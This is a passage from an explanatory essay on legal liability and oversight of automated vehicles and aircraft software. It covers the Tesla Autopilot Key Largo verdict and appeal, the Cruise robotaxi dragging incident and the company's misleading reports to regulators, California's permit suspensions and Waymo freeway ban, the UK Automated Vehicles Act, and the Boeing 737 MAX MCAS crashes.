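Tesla's answer on geofencing is much weaker. Its own manual listed the roads that Autosteer was meant for, so a geofence would have been a pre-set limit based on Tesla's own judgement. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. Tesla did not respond. It stresses that the plaintiffs' experts named no comparable 2019 car with all three features, but since 2017 General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver.

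Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove. Their experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Drivers also reach for phones in cars without Autopilot, and some run the stop sign at that junction. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, thought McGee had relied on the car to cover for him, but admitted it would be "speculative" to say he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Still, a driver steering by himself on a dark road has an obvious reason not to search the floor. The strikeouts support a more specific argument. Tesla later recalled its cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls, and Cummings said McGee would "probably" have been suspended from using it that day under the new rules.

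The claim about warnings seems weaker than the one about geofencing, because about a minute before the crash Tesla displayed a warning that pressing the accelerator stops the cruise control from braking. In the appeal, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, such as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. That describes the danger too broadly, because many drivers would not guess that the accelerator has this effect.

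### Marketing as a ground of liability

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had taught drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the video were staged, and a Tesla crashed during its production. In 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the radar would detect anything dense, even "an alien spaceship", and trigger braking. Two days before the Key Largo crash, he compared a human supervising a sufficiently reliable car to a lift operator with a lever.

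A claim for misrepresentation normally requires that someone relied on the false statement. A bystander has not bought the car or read the statement, so her claim depends on what the driver believed. No evidence showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. But he said he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas hands-free.

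The misrepresentation claim failed, but the jury still heard about Tesla's marketing. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants in such cases, describes the marketing as central to whether Tesla deserved punitive damages. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs misled the jury with Musk's predictions about future cars. That is fair for some of the statements, but the 2016 claim about radar concerned equipment in Tesla's existing cars.

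The product's name is stronger evidence because every driver sees it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, found the word "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Cummings had no study of her own showing that the name confused people, but Tesla had commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself. Even that share is worrying because the mistake can kill other people.

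Lawsuits over Tesla's marketing have had mixed results elsewhere. In California, the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez sued Tesla after he died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine. A federal judge called the name misleading and let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla settled that case before trial. But a federal appeals court has undone a class action that accused Tesla of misleading buyers about self-driving, Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports. Those buyers complained about what they had paid for, which is a different injury from a bystander's death.

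### How the jury built the award

The jury first valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and $70 million was for Angulo. The jury then applied the percentages of fault.

| $ million | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
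| McGee's share (67%) | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla pays | | | 242.6 |

Florida applies several-only liability to such cases, so each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint liability, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million. Tesla does not owe the other $86.4 million, and McGee will not pay it because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

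The jury set the $200 million in punitive damages for Tesla alone. Compensatory damages make up for a loss, so a jury can split them between the parties who caused it. Punitive damages punish one defendant for its own conduct and deter others from doing the same. McGee's recklessness did not make Tesla's decisions any better, so his 67% share of the fault was no reason to reduce Tesla's punishment.

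The legal test for punitive damages is also much stricter. The plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For manufacturers, Florida's supreme court has described the standard as a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Its share of the compensatory damages was less than that, so going to trial cost Tesla more only because of the punitive award.

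### Judge Bloom's refusal to set the verdict aside

Tesla asked Bloom to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or reduce the damages. A judge can enter judgment against a jury's verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence, so Bloom did not need to agree with the 67/33 split to uphold it. In February 2026 she rejected the motion, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

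Tesla had also objected that the jury heard about its handling of the crash data, noting that before the trial Bloom had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. But in October 2025, two months after the verdict, she sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Few victims could find someone able to recover such data, and without it, proving what the car had detected would have been much harder.

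### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia (No. 26-10858). The attorneys general of all three states support Tesla, as do the Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business law firm and policy centre. The states want the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, or at least to reduce the punitive damages.

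On liability, the Chamber argues that the verdict punishes innovation. The plaintiffs say that the Model S needed geofencing and a camera because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them, so Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance. The Chamber adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions.

The Chamber's concern about incentives is reasonable, but the comparison between cars with and without Autopilot is less odd than it suggests. A feature that makes drivers less attentive creates a risk that an ordinary car doesn't have, and its maker can sensibly be asked to control that risk. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a high degree of control over the car but only weak checks on drivers' attention, which encouraged drivers to rely on it.

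Tesla also made a narrower argument to Bloom, that it was entitled to a new trial if any one of the theories put to the jury lacked enough evidence. This argument could be more dangerous for the plaintiffs because, if the appeals court agrees, it could overturn the verdict over the weak theory about braking, even though the jury might have reached that verdict on geofencing alone.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) addresses only the punitive damages. It says a manufacturer should not pay them if it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less at fault than someone else. It relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. The court noted that Tesla had followed industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned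 whether the plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages, not a verdict after a full trial. The foundation replies that the plaintiff in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

According to the foundation, the plaintiffs answer that Autopilot itself induces reckless driving. The foundation compares this to blaming Apple when a driver looks at an iPhone, a claim that another federal appeals court has rejected. The comparison is not very close, because Apple does not sell the iPhone as a system that helps drive the car.

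Tesla could save a large sum in a more technical dispute over Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensatory damages awarded. The plaintiffs calculate the cap from the full $129 million, as Bloom did, which gives $387 million. Tesla and its supporters calculate it from Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million. The Chamber points out that, under the plaintiffs' method, a defendant that was 1% at fault for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages.

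This is probably Tesla's best argument for a partial win. The Florida Supreme Court used the lower figure in a 2023 tobacco case when it assessed whether a punitive award was proportionate. The plaintiffs can reply that Tesla helped cause $129 million of harm, however much of it Tesla has to pay for. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution caps the punitive damages at the amount of its compensatory damages.

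| If the Eleventh Circuit... | Punitive damages ($ million) | Tesla's total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| upholds the judgment | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| applies the cap to Tesla's share | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| allows only a one-to-one ratio | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| rejects punitive damages | 0 | 42.6 |
| finds Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

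### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

Eight months after the Key Largo crash, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first American felony case against a driver using a widely sold driver assistance system. They did not charge Tesla. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

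A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel. If the sensors were right, Riad was passing Tesla's test of attention as he drove towards the red light. The Florida plaintiffs argued that this test was a design defect. In Riad's case, that argument could at most have made him look less culpable, because Tesla was not on trial and a criminal court cannot divide the fault for a death and assign 67% of it to the driver.

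Charging Tesla would have been difficult in either state. The Miami jury found Tesla's conduct bad enough for punitive damages, a level of misconduct that Florida's courts compare to manslaughter, but it needed only clear and convincing evidence. A prosecutor would have had to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, against a company whose drivers had agreed to watch the road.

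## San Francisco, 2023: the Cruise robotaxi and cars with no driver

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped with her underneath it, then pulled away and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which had both developed and deployed it. The car was empty, so it had no operator for prosecutors to charge, unlike in Tempe, and no driver to share the blame, unlike in Key Largo.

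Most of the public evidence comes from two reviews that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman advises readers to assume that both reviews show the company in the best possible light.

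### Two collisions in three seconds

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. As she did, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. She cleared its lane, but oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane.

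| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops, having run over her with a front wheel |
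| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Slowing | Uneven wheel rotation triggers an automatic stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had started to brake as soon as she landed in its lane. A human driver could not have reacted in time, since even an attentive one takes more than a second. But Exponent also suggested that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

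Koopman's main criticism concerns the seconds before that. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the robotaxi accelerated. Its software was tracking the woman and the Nissan, whose paths were about to cross, but did not account for a possible collision between them. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". But a car knocking a pedestrian into the next lane is not very unusual, so Cruise would have struggled to argue in a negligence case that the harm was unforeseeable.

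Still, the police considered the Nissan's driver "most at fault" for the accident. That driver fled, and the police had not found them when Koopman wrote in 2024.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software classified each collision by severity and set the car's response accordingly. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic, after a less serious side impact.

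The software used tracking data from just before the impact to infer where the car had hit the woman. At that moment, the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded her position as beside the car and the collision as a side impact.

Even then, the car should not have needed to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not recognise them as part of a person.

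Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car did roughly what Cruise had designed it to do with the information it had. A product liability case would therefore have been about the design, and the woman's lawyers could have proposed a simple alternative in which the car, after hitting anything that might be a person, stayed still until a human had looked. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

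The argument for pulling over was that stationary robotaxis block traffic, which San Francisco's emergency services had complained about for months. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suspects that these complaints led to the pull-over rule, although the published reviews do not explain why the rule existed. The complaints were reasonable, but they hardly justify moving immediately after hitting a person. A short wait for remote staff would have blocked one lane for perhaps a minute.

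### What the remote staff could see and do

Cruise had a remote assistance centre in Arizona, staffed by contractors who could not steer the cars and did not watch them continuously. Each car drove on its own unless its software signalled for help.

The car sent a request for help after the collision, but it began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping, without waiting for a reply. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, apparently with slightly delayed video and sound. One saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

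If the remote staff connected at five seconds, the car would move for less than four seconds more. To shorten the dragging, they would have had to understand a delayed picture, decide to intervene and get a command to the car in that time. Eight minutes after the crash, emergency responders asked the staff to keep the car stationary, which suggests they could do so. But that ability could not have prevented a movement that began before anyone was watching.

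Only the automatic check on wheel rotation stopped the dragging. Cruise had designed the check to catch mechanical problems, but here it worked as a pre-set limit. The software never detected that a person was causing the problem. Without the check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. This is convincing for the car's second movement, because anyone sitting inside would have noticed that it had just run over someone. The operator in Tempe, by contrast, had to spot a hazard in the dark after hours of uneventful driving. Cruise's remote staff did notice, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at the company called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

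### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed regulators later that day.

In those briefings, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. Its staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging unless someone asked. Connection problems interrupted the video in three of the briefings, including those with the federal regulator NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that Cruise's deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

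Cruise was less open with journalists. It showed them a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Its communications team kept saying this for hours after its senior members learned it was untrue.

NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes in writing, including what happened after the impact. Cruise's first two reports, filed one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed a paralegal who had worked with little oversight, but Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft with the same omission.

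Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal crime that requires a similar intent. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, the company had given NHTSA a false record to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation.

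### What Cruise was punished for

| Type of consequence | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 | Unsafe cars and misleading the DMV |
| Recall | 950 cars, in November 2023 | The software's response to collisions |
| Civil claim | A reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million | The woman's injuries |
| State penalty | $112,500, in 2024 | Misleading the state's Public Utilities Commission |
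| Federal civil penalty | $1.5 million, in September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Criminal case | A $500,000 fine, in November 2024 | A false crash report |

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps its promises. Cruise agreed to set up a compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. NHTSA had penalised Cruise two months earlier (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024).

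These three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise told the authorities or left out, not for running over the woman or dragging her. Only the settlement made Cruise pay for her injuries, and it was several times larger than the penalties combined.

The missing Nissan driver probably also influenced the settlement. California holds defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Cruise could therefore have had to pay all the woman's medical bills, even those for injuries the Nissan caused. It could not easily have blamed anyone else for the dragging.

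The suspension is harder to classify because the DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks the department was arguably reacting more to feeling deceived than to the crash itself. The DMV acted 11 days after Cruise properly showed it the full video. That timing fits Koopman's view, but the DMV may also have acted because it had only just learned how dangerous the car's behaviour was.

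The suspension damaged Cruise far more than the fines did. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Suspending a permit stops the whole fleet

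If a human driver runs someone over, a court can take that one driver off the road by revoking their licence. Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a dangerous rule in one car is probably in all of them. A regulator can stop the whole fleet at once by suspending the company's permit, which in effect gives the regulator a kill switch.

In California, a company cannot run a driverless service on public roads until the state's DMV approves its application. The DMV must first be satisfied that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury, according to a letter about the robotaxi company Waymo from the state commission that regulates paid rides (CPUC, 2026). The DMV can also restrict a service without stopping it. In August 2023, the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine.

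This kind of kill switch is meant to protect other people from later crashes, as it is far too slow to help the person under the car. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, and the company kept its cars on the road in the meantime. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

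The delay also explains why it makes sense to punish a company for incomplete reports. The developer has the video, the sensor logs and the engineers who can interpret them, so a regulator often depends on it to know when a suspension is needed. If companies were punished no more for hiding a defect than for admitting it, they would have a reason to keep quiet. Cruise's fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors and would have been a weak deterrent without the suspension.

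### California's notices and the Waymo freeway ban

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, so police in California had no obvious way to ticket a car without one. In April 2026, the DMV approved rules that let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). The rules implement a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026. The law calls the citation a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" and sets no fine for it, but the company must forward each notice to the DMV, which can use it as evidence when deciding whether to restrict a permit.

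The state's new rules also let local officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars during an emergency. Cars already inside must leave. A company whose cars ignore the order may have its permit restricted or suspended, Automotive Fleet reports. The rules also set standards for remote staff, who had played a limited role in the Cruise crash.

California's approach was soon tested on freeways, where Waymo had begun offering public rides in late 2025. In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the software, and resumed the rides in July.

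On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 while workers cleared debris. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

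On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also paused its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

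A notice for each of the three cars would have achieved little on its own, because the problem was probably in software the whole fleet shared. The permit restriction applied to every car within a week of the incident, before anyone was hurt. It was much narrower than Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets, and the company was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

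Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, a ban could lead to more deaths by sending passengers back to human drivers, which is a good reason to keep any ban narrow. But an average over all journeys is weak evidence of the risk to a road worker standing in a closed lane. The June recall was meant to remove that risk, so the DMV had good reason to demand evidence this time, most of which will have to come from Waymo.

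### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act

California mostly adapted its existing permits and traffic rules to cover self-driving cars, whereas the UK Parliament created new legal roles relating to them in Great Britain through the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

| Role | Who has it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the car's manufacturer or software developer | Making sure that the car keeps driving safely and legally |
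| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control while it drives itself | Taking over when the car asks |
| Licensed operator | A company that runs cars with no user-in-charge | Overseeing journeys and dealing with problems |

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorities pursue the authorised entity. The user must still insure the car and keep it roadworthy, and the immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. That could produce a moral crumple zone if the warnings are too short or too easy to miss, much as the autopilot's handover did on Flight 447.

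The immunity would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe or the Tesla driver in Key Largo. The Act covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them, and both drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator. Cruise would probably have been both the operator and the authorised entity. Regulators could have fined it or suspended its authorisation, as in California. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they must disclose. The penalties are heavier if the hidden danger later kills or seriously injures someone.

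An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an insured car causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who does not need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Under this system, the woman in San Francisco could have claimed from the robotaxi's insurer even though the Nissan's driver had disappeared. The insurer might have paid her less because she crossed against the signal. It would then have to prove negligence or a defect to get its money back from the developer. The technical evidence would be just as hard to interpret, but unlike most injured pedestrians, an insurer can afford engineers and has an incentive to use them in many cases.

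Most of this system is not yet operating. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers are bringing it into force in stages and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody in Britain can rely on the user-in-charge's immunity in late 2026. The government brought forward a separate permit scheme so that companies could begin small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it applied only to cars on an official list of automated vehicles, which was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act.

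## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that pilots could not use in time

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, and all 346 people on board died. In both cases, a false sensor reading caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Each plane had two trained pilots who could reach a pair of switches that would disable MCAS, whereas the Cruise robotaxi had nobody inside to stop it. Boeing was the developer, the airlines were the deployers and the pilots were the operators.

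### What MCAS did

Boeing based the MAX on an older 737 but gave it larger engines. In tests, the new engines and their housings tended to lift the nose when the plane was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter this tendency, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*.

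MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots raise the nose by pulling on the control column, which moves panels on the stabiliser's rear edge. To avoid pulling constantly, they also adjust the angle of the whole stabiliser, which they call trimming. They normally trim with electric switches on the control wheel, but they can also turn a large wheel beside their seats by hand.

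MCAS trimmed the nose down without a pilot's command if the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was too high. The plane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight and did not check it against the other. When a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS stopped for five seconds, then trimmed down again if the reading was still too high. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, this cycle could continue indefinitely.

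The pilots could reverse each stabiliser movement, but more slowly than MCAS had made it. On Flight 610, for example, MCAS once moved the stabiliser 1.5 degrees in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back.

On other 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts any nose-down trim. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing also disabled this older protection whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was supposed to work while a pilot was pulling back.

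The cut-out switches existed because a fault can make the trim motor of any 737 run by itself, which pilots call a runaway stabiliser. The switches cut the motor's power, and the pilots then trim by hand. The cut-out switches were therefore a kill switch for MCAS, while the electric trim switches were an override.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The day before the crash, engineers in Denpasar replaced the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, but the installation test did not reveal this.

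On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall, and kept shaking for 96 minutes. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the plane was diving. More than two minutes later, after MCAS had trimmed the nose down at least three times, the captain decided he had a runaway stabiliser and turned off the stabiliser motor with the cut-out switches. When he later turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and flew on to Jakarta.

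The captain told the engineers there about the conflicting speed and altitude readings, but not about the shaking column or his use of the cut-out switches, so they worked on the wrong parts.

Boeing intended every MAX to display a cockpit warning when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a supplier's software displayed it only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20% of airlines that had. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. KNKT concluded that the crew would most likely have reported the warning had it appeared, and that the standard check for it would have exposed the faulty sensor.

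Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain kept trimming the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and read it out. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming.

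| Seconds before the recording ended | Who or what trimmed | Stabiliser setting afterwards (lower means more nose-down) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS, for 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) | |
| 46 | First officer, for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 39 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then first officer for 1 | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 35 | First officer, for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS, for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
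| 18 | First officer, for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 11 | MCAS, for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 8 | First officer, for 2 seconds | | |
| 1 | MCAS, until the end | | |

Over this period MCAS trimmed down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for only 10. The captain had held the plane's altitude by keeping the trim setting above 5.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The directive told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight.

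On 10 March 2019, shortly after Flight 302 took off, its left sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this before MCAS trimmed again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the plane was still out of balance from the first. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and used them.

Using the cut-out switches stopped MCAS, but it left the stabiliser in a nose-down position and disabled the electric switches that could have corrected it. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and reported that it was not working. The engines were still close to take-off power, and the faster a plane flies, the harder it is to turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. On the MAX, either cut-out switch disabled both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric switches, whereas pilots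 of the previous generation of 737s could cut off the automatic trim alone.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the electric switches, so the crew had probably turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the plane dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

A note in the FAA's directive mentioned that pilots could use the electric switches to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power. The note presented this step as optional, but it was probably the most important one on Flight 302.

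### The assumption that pilots would react at once

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and rated the danger as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". "Major" meant extra work for the crew or some loss of control. The rating determined how strict the safety requirements were for everything MCAS depended on, including its sensors.

That rating relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, immediately trim against it and, if it continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

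Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but the test left out most of what made the real failure confusing. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that might trigger MCAS, so the pilots did not face a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. On the real flights, those warnings began at about take-off, before MCAS activated, and suggested an airspeed problem. MCAS also stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, so the stabiliser's movement did not look like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise.

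A 2012 simulator test suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds, rather than the expected four, to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic.

The NTSB found that the three crews who faced the failure each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Uber had made a similar mistake in relying on one person to compensate for its software, but Rafaela Vasquez was looking away from the road, while these pilots were paying close attention and had too many warnings to interpret.

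### Why MCAS was not in the manuals

Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, which was easier if the two planes appeared to fly alike.

There was also a technical argument for the omission, which would have been reasonable if an MCAS failure had looked like an ordinary runaway, but it didn't. MCAS was supposed to activate very rarely, and pilots already had a procedure for cutting power to the motor, which would stop it whatever the cause. To recognize when to use that procedure, pilots needed to know that software could trim the nose down, stop and start again.

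### What a usable override needs

Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that, after the crashes, Boeing maintained that pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed the existing procedure. That procedure had saved the same plane the day before the Lion Air crash, but an override needs more than a working switch to be usable.

The people in charge have to know that the system exists and how to stop it. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit ruling in the criminal case against Boeing, attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. A firm can lack this knowledge even about its own software, as the trading company Knight Capital did in 2012.

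The Ethiopian crew had been told about the danger, but that knowledge was of little use without a recognisable signal. No alert in their cockpit identified MCAS or showed which of several checklists to follow first. The message about disagreeing sensors would have helped, though it gave pilots no instructions.

Pilots also need time to think. Flight 610 stayed in the air for more than nine minutes after the first automatic nose-down movement, but for much of that time the captain had to counter MCAS about every 15 seconds, and air traffic controllers gave the crew eight heading changes. The crew that landed safely had a third pilot, who could watch the plane while the others worked.

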